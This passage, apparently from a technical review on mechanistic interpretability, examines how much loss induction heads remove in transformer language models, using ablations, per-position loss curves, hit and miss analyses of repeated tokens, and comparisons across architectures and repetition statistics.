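The experimenters selected these positions by their current token. For each pair of successive tokens in the corpus, A and then B, they computed the loss on B under a bigram table and under a simple induction rule. The rule adds β × (m − n) to the log-odds of B's bigram probability, where β is a constant, m is the number of earlier A's in the text that were followed by B, and n is the number followed by something else. With β = 1.5 and two earlier A's, a bigram probability of 0.01 rises to 0.17 if B followed both, and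 stays at 0.01 if B followed only one. The experimenters selected a token A if the rule's average loss after it was lower than the bigram table's by more than a small threshold.

The test positions therefore favor induction, but they include every occurrence of a listed token, even the first in a text, where there is nothing to copy yet. The selection also compares induction only with bigrams, so a one-layer model's crude copying might work just as well after some listed tokens.

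The unit of the 0.053 difference between the two losses is unclear. Taken literally, the description of the experiment implies an average over the selected positions. But an average loss of 0.160 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.85 for the right token, which is remarkably high for a two-layer model. The experiment may instead have averaged over all positions, counting the loss at unselected positions as zero.

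The two readings give very different estimates of how much loss the heads remove. If the selected positions made up 5% of the text, the literal reading would give a reduction of 0.053 nats per selected position, which contributes only about 0.003 nats per token over the whole text. The other reading would give 1.06 nats per selected position and 0.053 per token. The relative increase in loss is about a third under either reading, so it is the safer figure to quote.

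The experimenters then let the induction heads receive the correct text only along certain routes and measured how much of the 0.053 this recovered. They tested the queries, keys and values separately, then all three together.

| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-step circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention weights from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
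| The same, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those four treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The account that recovers 91% lets four heads behave as they normally do, so it is not necessarily the best one. The last two accounts recover slightly less but are more specific. The exceptions in the last row cover cases where the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern. For example, after "a" or "an" it tends to attend two tokens back.

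In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the three separate ones, as expected if errors in the queries, keys and values each weakened the heads by an independent factor. For the four-step circuit, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured figure is 0.35. The queries are the weakest part of the four-step account, in which they depend only on the current token.

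A plain induction head could remove more than 35% as much loss as these heads do. Every route that the four-step account leaves out carries information from an unrelated text, which can mislead heads that normally rely on those routes but would not affect a head that had never used them.

Percentages of recovered loss can also make a poor explanation look good, particularly when the ablated model is very bad. In a companion experiment on a model that checks whether parentheses balance, one explanation recovered 72% of the loss but still left a loss of 1.22 nats. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, so giving every sequence a 0.26 probability of being balanced would have produced a loss of 0.57. Reporting the losses alongside the percentages avoids this problem.

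Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a cleaner test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He and his colleagues replaced the attention weights of a head in a two-layer model with idealized ones and left the rest of the head unchanged. They then measured how much of the loss added by ablating the head they could recover this way. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99%. Making the induction head attend only to the first token of the text and to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered a further 10%.

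Each percentage is a share of the loss increase from ablating that particular head, so the totals differ. The 99% means that "attend to the previous token" almost completely describes where that head needs to look. The 65% means that an induction head reduces loss by more than the basic induction rule accounts for. If ablating the head raised the loss by 0.20 nats per token, exact matches on one token would account for about 0.13 nats and matches on two tokens for another 0.02. The remaining 0.05 would come from other details of where the head attends, which may include looser forms of matching or tasks unrelated to induction. Ablation alone can't separate these parts.

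### Evidence from large models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where their evidence is mainly correlational. They note that testing every head takes much more compute in a larger model, because there are more heads to test and each test runs the larger model. They estimate that the compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large takes about 10,000 times as much compute to test. Measuring how much loss the induction heads remove as a group would take far less. Once prefix-matching scores have identified the heads, it requires only one additional run per checkpoint, with all of them removed.

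Ablation results would be harder to interpret in a large model than in a two-layer one. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends to the matching word when the same passage appears in English, French and German. This head also has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens, so if an ablation selected heads by this score, the loss reduction attributed to induction would include the head's contribution to translation.

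In deeper models, ablation can also understate how much loss a head removes, because later layers often compensate for the missing head. This self-repair occurs in GPT-2 Large, Pythia-1B and Llama-7B, among other models, and its size varies from head to head. The measured rise in loss includes the effect of this compensation, so it can be much smaller than the head's direct contribution.

Later work on larger models has mostly measured task accuracy rather than loss. Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured the effect on accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) also use accuracy for their main comparison. They argue that learning a task from examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate.

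Changes in accuracy can't be converted into changes in training loss. On a question with two possible answers, lowering the probability of the right one from 0.55 to 0.45 makes the model's answer wrong but adds only 0.20 nats of loss. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.55 adds 0.59 nats and leaves the answer correct. Prompts made of worked examples are also unlike most training text. Function-vector heads could therefore matter more on these prompts even if induction heads remove more of the training loss.

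## Where the gain falls across token positions

Induction heads can only copy a continuation that the text already contains, so they should reduce loss only slightly near the start of a text and more further in. A plot of loss against token position would show this pattern, but an average over all tokens doesn't.

### Reading the gain from loss by position

Olsson and colleagues ran each checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and averaged the loss at each position, which gives a curve of 512 averages per checkpoint. The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

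A single curve shows how much a model improves as a text goes on. The payoff of a mechanism at a given position is the gap between two such curves, one for the model and one for a baseline, on the same texts. The losses below are invented:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer baseline | 4.10 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Two-layer model | 3.95 | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

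The two-layer model's loss is lower by 0.15 nats at token 50 and by 0.40 nats at token 500. Its in-context learning score is higher by only the difference, 0.25 nats, which leaves out the 0.15-nat reduction already present at token 50. Measuring the overall reduction in nats per token requires averaging the gap over all positions.

Likewise, between two checkpoints of one model, the rise in the score equals the fall in loss at token 500 minus the fall in loss at token 50.

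Averages at single positions are noisy because each text contributes only one token to each average. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* by averaging over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510.

These plots usually have a logarithmic position axis, because loss falls steeply over the first few tokens and slowly afterwards. The log scale makes late positions look less important than they are, since in a 512-token context the second half of the positions takes up only a ninth of the axis.

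The measured averages are safer to use than a smooth curve fitted to them. Researchers disagree about the curve's shape, so fitting one adds another source of error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss falls as a power of the token's position. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fits a hyperbola whose parameters change during training, and finds that a power law leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained at over 95% of checkpoints.

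A position can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the amount of context. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss in image models is highest at the first pixels and near the center of the picture. Text may have a milder version of this if many samples begin with a title or a standard opening. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) avoids the problem by using a dataset with each sequence rotated by a random amount, so that all positions are about equally hard given the same amount of context. A lower loss at token 100 than at token 90 then means that the model benefits from tokens at least 90 places back. If the loss curve is flat, either those tokens contain nothing useful or the model can't use them.

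### The jump during the phase change

In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the score is below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats afterwards, where it stays for the rest of training. The phase change therefore raises the score by at least about 0.25 nats, which means the loss at token 500 falls by at least that much more than the loss at token 50. Olsson and colleagues also write that over 75% of the final score forms during the phase change, which would put the starting value below 0.1 nats and the rise above 0.3.

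The jump doesn't depend on the choice of those two positions. Olsson and colleagues also plotted how quickly loss falls for each proportional increase in context. Before the phase change, loss largely stops improving around token 50, but after the change it keeps improving well past that point. Going from token 50 to token 500 takes 3.3 doublings of the context, so a score of 0.4 amounts to 0.12 nats per doubling, compared with less than 0.05 before the phase change. This order fits an observation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that models learn short-range information before longer-range patterns.

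The one-layer model never makes the jump, as expected if induction heads cause it, but it differs from deeper models in other ways too. Olsson and colleagues ran a better test by blending each token's key with the key of the token before it. With this change, a one-layer model does make the jump, and a two-layer model makes it earlier than usual. So the ordinary one-layer model seems to lack access to the preceding token when it matches keys, which induction needs. Olsson and colleagues consider this evidence weak for large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

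### Why the payoff grows with position

The further into a text a token lies, the more likely it is to have occurred before. Very common tokens repeat almost immediately, so most of the later increase in this chance comes from rarer ones. If tokens occurred independently, a token that makes up 5% of the text would have a 92% chance of appearing in the first 49 positions. A token that makes up 0.1% would have a 5% chance of appearing after 49 positions and a 39% chance after 499. Real texts repeat rare words more than this, because a text about the Dursleys, for example, keeps mentioning them.

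Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of a token probably also helps more when the token is rare. Many different words follow "the", while "D" in a text about the Dursleys is usually followed by the same token. The reduction in loss at each repeated token may therefore grow with position, as the number of repeats does.

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) provides indirect evidence for this. It keeps the predicted token fixed and varies how much preceding text the model sees. For GPT-J, an openly available language model, loss on most parts of speech levels off at 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns are the hardest class to predict when the context is short, but their loss keeps falling, and from 162 tokens on they are easier than common nouns. Names are an obvious target for copying, though this experiment doesn't separate induction from other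 uses of context.

Aoyama and colleagues measured frequency and reliability in English web text at different context sizes. Frequency rose by roughly the same amount each time the context doubled, while the growth in reliability slowed. More than 95% of contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens contained no repeated pair, while very few contexts of 1,024 tokens, if any, lacked one. They show the values in a box plot and give few of them as numbers. They guess, based on contexts of 32 tokens, that induction heads need a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15, which gives a rough idea of the values in short contexts.

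The reliability figures probably overstate how much more predictable repeated tokens become as the context grows, because a match with any earlier continuation counts and a longer context contains more continuations. If only the latest continuation counted, reliability could grow more slowly or not at all.

Both measures are also averages over a whole context, so they can't go straight into a calculation for token 500. For frequency, the conversion is simple. Let F(C) be the average frequency in contexts of C tokens, and suppose it grows as a + b ln C. The first C positions then contain C × F(C) repeats, and the frequency at position C is the rate at which this count grows:

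- frequency at position C = d(C × F(C))/dC = F(C) + b

The frequency at the end of a context is therefore higher than the average over that context by a constant b. This holds only over the range where the frequency grows logarithmically, which it can't do indefinitely because a frequency can't exceed 1.

Suppose that frequency is 0.3 at token 50 and 0.6 at token 500. Then b is 0.13, and the averages over contexts of those lengths are 0.17 and 0.47. Using these averages in the payoff formula for tokens 50 and 500 would underestimate the payoff at both.

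With a reliability of 0.3 and a baseline probability of 0.05, also invented, a uniform copying correction can reduce the loss by at most 0.10 nats at token 50 and 0.19 at token 500. If induction heads achieved these reductions and nothing else changed, the score would rise by only the difference, 0.10. The average reduction over the first 500 tokens would be 0.15 nats per token, so the score would understate it by about a third.

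The score can also overstate the average gain. If reliability were 0.3 at token 50 but 0.4 at token 500, the gain at token 500 would be 0.33 nats and the score would rise by 0.24. That is close to the minimum rise Olsson and colleagues observed, but the match is a coincidence. A rise of 0.25 could come from a gain that grows from 0.05 to 0.30 nats or from 0.25 to 0.50.

The score also leaves out most of the positions these models trained on. Olsson and colleagues used contexts of 8,192 tokens, and 94% of those positions come after token 500. The loss at every position contributes to the gradient. If the gain keeps growing past token 500, as the frequency measurements suggest for long documents, the gain in training could be considerably larger than an estimate from 512-token texts.

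### The nearly constant score across model sizes

After the phase change, the score is about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from a two-layer model to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in all the models.

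Olsson and colleagues checked whether this result depends on comparing tokens 50 and 500. They compared the loss at the final token of the full context, number 8,192, with the loss at various earlier positions. The difference in loss again varied only slightly with model size. By some of these measures, small models improved slightly more than large ones, particularly around token 100. Olsson and colleagues think the small models are making easy gains there that the large ones have already made in the first few tokens.

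They attribute the early advantage to large models' ability to extract more from a very short context, partly because these models have more knowledge of the world. The later improvement then starts from a lower loss, so on this view a reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model to achieve than for a small one. They admit that they can't explain why large models' greater ability should offset this difficulty so exactly. They also raise the possibility that context and general knowledge supply mostly different information, in which case the remaining reductions wouldn't get harder at all.

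These two explanations have different implications for induction. Suppose a large model's general knowledge already gives earlier continuations a probability of 0.15, rather than 0.05. With the frequencies and reliability of the first example, copying then adds only 0.02 nats to the score, down from 0.10. Better matching or other mechanisms would have to add the other 0.08 to keep the total constant. But if general knowledge rarely helps with repeated tokens, the probability stays at 0.05 and copying adds 0.10 nats in both models. Both cases are compatible with the same score, so the score doesn't show that induction contributes a fixed 0.25 or 0.4 nats in models of every size.

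The same caution applies to the flat score after the phase change. Loss at token 50 continues to fall while the score stays flat, so loss at token 500 must be falling just as fast. Mechanisms that form later could account for part of that fall. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. The large models also have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most at double the step count of the previous one, so we could miss brief changes in the score.

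### What else changes the score

The score also depends on ordinary prediction, so removing a skip-trigram head can raise it. Improving a model can lower it, for example if loss falls by 0.2 nats at token 50 but only 0.1 at token 500.

The score can also mislead in comparisons between intact models. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens: a grown model, which started shallow and duplicated layers during training, and a looped model, which ran a block of layers twice. Both alternatives improved more than the standard model between early and late positions, but they predicted early tokens worse, especially the first eight. The grown model caught up only around token 1,000, and the looped model stayed behind to the end of the context. The models with higher scores therefore made worse predictions over the whole range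 that the score covers. Part of their larger improvement probably comes from induction, since removing the heads that ranked highest for it raised late-token loss more in these two models than in the standard one.

*Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) compares several architectures, including recurrent and convolutional networks, and most of them show an abrupt rise in the score. An abrupt rise alone is therefore weak evidence for induction heads. Two of the networks, an LSTM and a DynamicConv, have similar validation losses but very different scores, and the paper warns against considering the score in isolation.

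The choice of positions can matter too, even though it made little difference for Olsson and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues also trained transformers on linear regression, where each context is a series of examples from one linear function. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), another version of their paper, uses one score over the early examples to measure how well the model identifies the function, and another over the later examples to measure how well it refines its estimate. During part of training, the first score improves while the second gets worse. A single pair of positions could therefore have shown improvement, decline or no change, depending on which positions were chosen.

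## Where the gain falls in repeated text

A token's position affects how much an induction head reduces the loss on it, mainly because later tokens are more likely to be repeats. Grouping tokens by whether they are repeats shows more directly where the loss decreases.

### Sorting the tokens

The first step is to run the trained model and the baseline on the same texts and record both losses at every position. The next is to mark each position with a repeated token as a hit or a miss, and every other position as unmatched. Each class contributes its share of positions times its average saving. With invented numbers:

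| Class | Share of positions | Average saving, nats | Contribution, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 15% | 1.20 | 0.180 |
| Misses | 35% | −0.10 | −0.035 |
| Unmatched | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| All | 100% | 0.15 | 0.150 |

Hits contribute more than the total gain because loss rises on misses. Hits would account for 120% of the gain here, so reporting the classes in nats is clearer than using percentages.

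Whether a position is a hit or a miss depends on the next token, which the model doesn't have as input when it predicts. A model that copied blindly would score very well on hits, so a report on hits should always include the misses. Unmatched positions are a useful check because strict induction has nothing to copy there. A large drop in loss at those positions must come from something else, such as general improvement between two checkpoints or a looser kind of matching.

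Estimating the average saving for a small class of tokens takes a lot of text. For one of their summaries, Olsson and colleagues kept one random token from each of 10,000 texts. A class with 5% of the positions would then contain about 500 tokens, and if savings had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the class average would have a standard error of 0.045 nats. Using all 512 tokens of each text would give about 256,000 tokens in the same class, though neighboring tokens aren't fully independent.

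### Repeated random tokens

The simplest repeated text is a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. If each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 65,536, no model can average less than 11.09 nats per token on the first copy. A trained language model does worse because it was trained to predict ordinary text. In the second copy, every token after the first is a hit, apart from occasional chance repeats. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 there has a loss of 0.11 nats, at least 10.98 nats per token lower than on the first copy.

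*FlexModel* (2023) uses this test to confirm that Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B has induction heads, and plots the loss at each token. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so if the tokens are drawn uniformly at random, the lowest possible average loss on the first copy is 10.37 nats.

A fall of 10 or 11 nats shows that a model can copy. Copying reduces loss far less on ordinary text, partly because ordinary text has many misses and unmatched positions, while the second random copy has almost none. The baseline also predicts ordinary text much better than random text. If it already gives the earlier continuation a probability of 0.05, even perfect copying lowers the loss by only 3.00 nats at a hit.

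Copying ability and average loss can also change by very different amounts. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) measures copying as the loss on the first paragraph of Harry Potter repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most damaging number of repetitions, a model's general loss matched that of a model 1.15 times smaller trained only on unique text, while its copying matched that of one 3 times smaller.

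Some copying tests don't use loss. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) joins 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens each, then repeats the first 12 tokens of one and checks whether the model supplies the ending. The 12-token cue lets the model match a much longer stretch of text than the basic induction rule does.

When natural text repeats, a model can use general statistics of language as well as the earlier copy. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) tested GPT-2 on passages of 10 to 570 words from spoken stories, each repeated up to 15 times. GPT-2's predictions became nearly perfect after a few presentations. The paper measures this with perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. It averages perplexity over tokens, which gives badly predicted tokens far more weight than averaging loss does. For example,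 two tokens with losses of 0 and 6 nats have an average loss of 3 nats, but their average perplexity is 202, which corresponds to a loss of 5.3 nats.

Heavy repetition can make exact copying harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) built 1,000-token inputs by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then changing some tokens at random. Three frontier models copied the inputs less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact, probably because a short match then fits many places and only one of them is the right place to continue from. Most tokens in such an input are still easy to predict, so the average loss could be low even when the full copy is wrong.

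### Hits and misses in Harry Potter

Olsson and colleagues compared each token's loss at the start and end of the phase change on the first paragraph of Harry Potter. Most of the changes were on repeated tokens. By the end of it, the model predicted the second occurrence of a sequence better, but did worse when a repeated token was followed by something different the second time.

Olsson and colleagues followed two tokens from one paragraph through training. One was the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", which appears several times, and it became much easier to predict during the phase change. The other, in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", became noticeably harder to predict, after both earlier cases of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an anecdote, since a single paragraph can't show how often either change happens.

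A wrong prediction from induction can raise the loss by a similar amount to what a correct one removes. Suppose that before the phase change, a model gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.2 and "Potter" 0.05 after "Mrs". If induction then raises "Dursley" to 0.7, the other tokens share 0.3 instead of 0.8, so "Potter" falls to 0.019.

- If "Dursley" comes next, the saving is ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 nats.
- If "Potter" comes next, the cost is ln(0.05/0.019), or 0.98 nats before rounding.

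At these probabilities, copying lowers the average loss only if more than 44% of such positions are hits. Of the three occurrences of "Mrs", the first has no earlier match, the second is a hit and the third is a miss, for a net saving of 0.27 nats.

A head that spreads its attention over several earlier continuations can still reduce loss at some misses, such as a fourth "Mrs" followed by "Dursley". It therefore helps to separate misses where the next token followed some earlier occurrence of the current token from those where it never did. Copying can reduce loss in the first group but usually increases it in the second.

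*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) isolates the effect of a repetition in prompts where a name appears twice. It makes a control prompt by replacing the second mention with a third name, then runs the original prompt with the model's internal state at the second mention replaced by the state from the control. The text stays the same, so a change in the prediction reflects the model's internal record of the repetition. The paper applies this method to two small models, at 65 and 46 checkpoints, and measures differences in logits. Making the same substitution at misses and measuring loss would show how much of the extra loss there comes from repetition.

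### How concentrated the gain is

A comparison of attention with other architectures suggests that the gain is concentrated in few tokens. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large text collection. Some used attention and others used gated convolutions, which combine earlier positions through filters that depend on distance instead of content. Such filters are poorly suited to finding repeats because repeats can occur at any distance.

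"AR hits" (for associative recall) are tokens that complete a bigram already seen in the same text, where the bigram occurred at most 1,250 times in training. They made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. The gap was largest for the bigrams that were rarest in training. On AR hits, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, against 3.43 for a convolution model 20 times its size, an advantage of 0.35 nats per AR hit.

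The losses for two smaller models show how the percentage arises:

| | Attention, 125 million parameters | Hyena, 158 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AR hits | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| Other tokens | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| All tokens | 2.40 | 2.45 |

The attention model's loss is 0.84 nats lower per AR hit than that of Hyena, a gated convolution. AR hits make up 6.4% of tokens, so this lowers the average loss by 0.054 nats per token, which is about the whole difference between the models. Hyena does slightly better on the other tokens. These include misses, so mistaken copying by the attention model could be part of the reason, but Hyena also has 26% more parameters.

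The losses are more reliable than some of the percentages. For larger models, with about 360 million parameters, the published perplexities imply a loss reduction of 0.66 nats per AR hit and an overall gap of 0.065 nats. With these values, Arora and colleagues' formula attributes about 65% of the gap to AR hits, but their table lists 98%. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

The cutoff of 1,250 excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize. But it is based only on the pair's count and not on how often the first token occurs, so it can be a poor guide to what a bigram table already predicts. These models trained on 10 billion tokens. If "the" made up 5% of them, a name that followed "the" 2,000 times would have a bigram probability of 0.000004, a loss of 12.4 nats. Copying the name could greatly reduce that loss, but the pair is too common to count as an AR hit. Conversely,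 a rare token might occur 1,000 times and always have the same continuation, and that pair would qualify even though a bigram table predicts it perfectly.

The 0.054 nats therefore does not measure how much loss induction heads remove. Gated convolutions can recall some repeats, so they are a stronger baseline than a predictor with no recall. The count also leaves out misses and common bigrams, and it includes matches with any earlier continuation, not just the latest.

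Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) later used the same division in *Just read twice* to compare ordinary recurrent models with one that can read the first part of a text in both directions. The new model did better on repeated bigrams that were rare in training, and its lead grew with the distance between the two occurrences. It did worse on rare bigrams that were not repeats, which the researchers attribute to computing its loss on only 65% as many training tokens. An average over all tokens would have mixed these two results.

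### Adding induction to other predictors

If induction supplies information that a predictor lacks, building it in should lower the loss. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding fixed matching heads to language models. Each head finds every earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens and attends equally to the token that followed each one. Training sets only what the head does with the information it collects.

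The paper's printed matching formula skips the current token because its index starts at 1. The index should start at 0, so that a head that matches one token compares the current token with the token before the one it attends to.

They trained models of equal size, with 340 million parameters, on 7 billion tokens of text. The savings in nats follow from their perplexities:

| Model | Perplexity without the heads | Perplexity with the heads | Saving, nats per token |
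|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 0.070 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 0.043 |
| GLA, one-token matches only | 15.65 | 15.54 | 0.007 |
| GLA, one- to three-token matches | 15.65 | 15.24 | 0.027 |

RetNet and GLA replace standard attention with mechanisms that need less computation. The transformer gained the most, 0.070 nats, although it can form induction heads of its own. This gain is what the ready-made heads add to whatever the transformer learned by itself. Part of it may come from having induction heads earlier in training. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the phase change lasted until about 5 billion tokens, so a transformer trained on 7 billion may have had little time to benefit from its own induction heads.

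Arora and colleagues added a narrower operation to their convolution models, one that acts only on exact repeats of bigrams. Adding it to fewer than 10% of the layers was enough to beat the attention baseline on the Pile, and it closed more than 80% of the gap on recall.

Induction can also supplement n-gram predictors, which count what followed the last few tokens in a corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a very large one that looks up the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in its corpus, and it predicts 47% of next tokens correctly. But it counts only text in its corpus, so it can't predict a name that an author has just invented, even after the name has appeared in the prompt.

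Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, added a hand-built induction step that searches the prompt. A later version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, combines exact matches with approximate ones, which a neural network scores for similarity. It improves next-token accuracy by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models, but this figure doesn't measure the change in loss.

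### Longer matches

The GLA results suggest that much of the gain from copying needs matches longer than one token. For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose also that "urs" has occurred four times, three times before "ley" and once before "leys". A head that matches only "urs" and copies in proportion to these counts gives "leys" a probability of 0.25. If the text now reads "The Durs", a match on "The", "D" and "urs" finds only the plural. Raising the probability of "leys" from 0.25 to 0.9 saves a further 1.28 nats. Matching only "D" and "urs" wouldn't help, because both names contain them.

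Akyürek and colleagues studied an eight-layer model trained on artificial languages and found how a transformer can do this. Heads in the second and third layers each attend to the previous token, and together they give each position a record of the two tokens before it. A head in the fifth layer compares these records with the last two tokens of the text, so in a sequence A B C ... A B, it attends to C.

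In this work, a "2-gram head" matches two tokens, whereas a "2-gram model" matches one and predicts the second. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to a 2-gram model's, and a deeper transformer's were closer to a 3-gram model's.

Models may learn to use longer matches in steps. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained small attention-only transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the last two. The models first used each token's overall frequency in the context, then matches on one token, then matches on two, with long plateaus in between. Models with a single head per layer never got past one-token matches.

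Long exact matches are precise but rare. A pair of tokens may have occurred once before in a text, or never, and a single earlier case is weak evidence of what comes next. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can work with such limited evidence by using soft attention, which gives partial weight to imperfect matches. A marker at the start of the text can also absorb some attention, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. For example, if the marker receives as much attention as one match, a single match gets half of the attention, while five matches together get five sixths. The head then copies more strongly when there are more matches, which reduces the loss from wrong predictions after a single earlier case.

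Sorting tokens by the latest one-token match puts some of this gain in the wrong class. In the sequence A B C ... D B E ... A B C, the one-token match for the last B predicts E, because E followed the previous B. The next token is C, so this counts as a miss, even though a two-token match on A B correctly predicts C. Sorting the tokens again by the longest match that precedes them would show how much of the saving depends on longer contexts.

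### Whole words and meanings

Large models can also copy a word or its meaning as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separate token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. To find concept heads, they looked for heads that help predict a later part of a word before the model has reached its first part. For example, if "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", such a head already carries information about "ax" when the next token is "w". Concept heads tend to attend to the end of the word, while token heads attend to its first token.

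They then ablated each group in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on lists of words. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads destroyed copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on verbatim copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since each group could copy them. Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

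With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, writing "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines". If the removal lowered the probability of "to" from 0.95 to 0.2, it would add 1.56 nats to the loss on that token. The loss would rise much less on words that are easier to predict from the sentence's meaning.

A strict bigram count misses the gain when a model translates an earlier word, because the two versions usually share no tokens. It can also record a miss when a head has improved the prediction. Olsson and colleagues describe a head run on lines of text that each contain a colon followed by a number labeling the line's template. At each colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. Each line's template is chosen at random from four, so if the four are equally likely, the most recent label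 is correct only a quarter of the time. The count records the other three quarters as misses, even when the head raises the probability of the correct label.

The count also includes some gains that don't require token induction. A repeated English word counts as a hit whether the model copies it token by token or as a whole, so measuring how much copying reduces loss on such words requires removing the heads for both kinds of copying together.

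## Changing the payoff to see whether the circuit still forms

Loss curves and ablations show how much induction heads reduce the loss once they exist, but not whether gradient descent builds them because of that reduction. A more direct test is to change how much the heads can reduce the loss, then train a new model. If the reduction drives formation, making it small enough should prevent the circuit from forming, and making it larger should produce the circuit in a model that would otherwise lack it.

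If induction heads never form when copying doesn't reduce the loss, then that reduction is necessary for them to form. It is sufficient only if a large enough reduction always produces the heads in a model with enough layers. Both claims follow from the simplest theory, that the circuit forms if and only if copying reduces the loss by more than some fixed number of nats per token.

An experimenter can change how much loss induction heads remove by making repetition in the training text rarer or less reliable, or by changing how much particular tokens count toward the loss. Both changes can have side effects, such as less training data or a different baseline.

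### Early experiments on repetition

Chan, Santoro and colleagues reported an early experiment in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), in which models read a series of labeled images and then labeled another. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the models relied more on the context and less on memorized labels when the data was bursty, meaning that the same image-label pairs clustered within a sequence. Burstiness raises frequency and reliability together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also measured how models solved a labeling task, so it provides only indirect evidence about attention heads in language models.

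When Hernandez and colleagues repeated the same documents many times across a training set, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, the model's copying suffered more than its general loss did. A smaller payoff for copying could explain this. A model that has memorized a document can predict its repeated phrases without looking back, so the baseline probability is higher and copying has less to add. Memorization may also have used up capacity that copying needed, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

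### The frequency and reliability grid

Aoyama and colleagues varied the frequency and reliability of repetition separately. They counted how often each token follows another in English web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated 64-token sequences from these counts. The first half of each sequence contains no repeated tokens. In the second half, they chose at random whether the next token repeats an earlier one, and whether a repeated token is followed by a token that followed it before.

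They combined ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 with six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and trained one model on each of the 60 resulting datasets. Every model had two layers with eight heads each. They measured the highest prefix-matching score of any head at the end of training.

Heads formed when both values were high and failed to form when either was too low. Aoyama and colleagues summarized the grid with a fitted curve, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

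- predicted score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322))

The predicted score is 0.5 where the expression inside σ is zero, which gives the boundary

- r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

The boundary lies at a reliability of 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01, 0.37 when it is 0.1, and 0.16 when it is 0.9. The fit has a mean squared error of 0.019, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.14. The fitted curve is also stricter than the researchers' description of the grid. They report that heads form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where the curve predicts a score of only 0.24.

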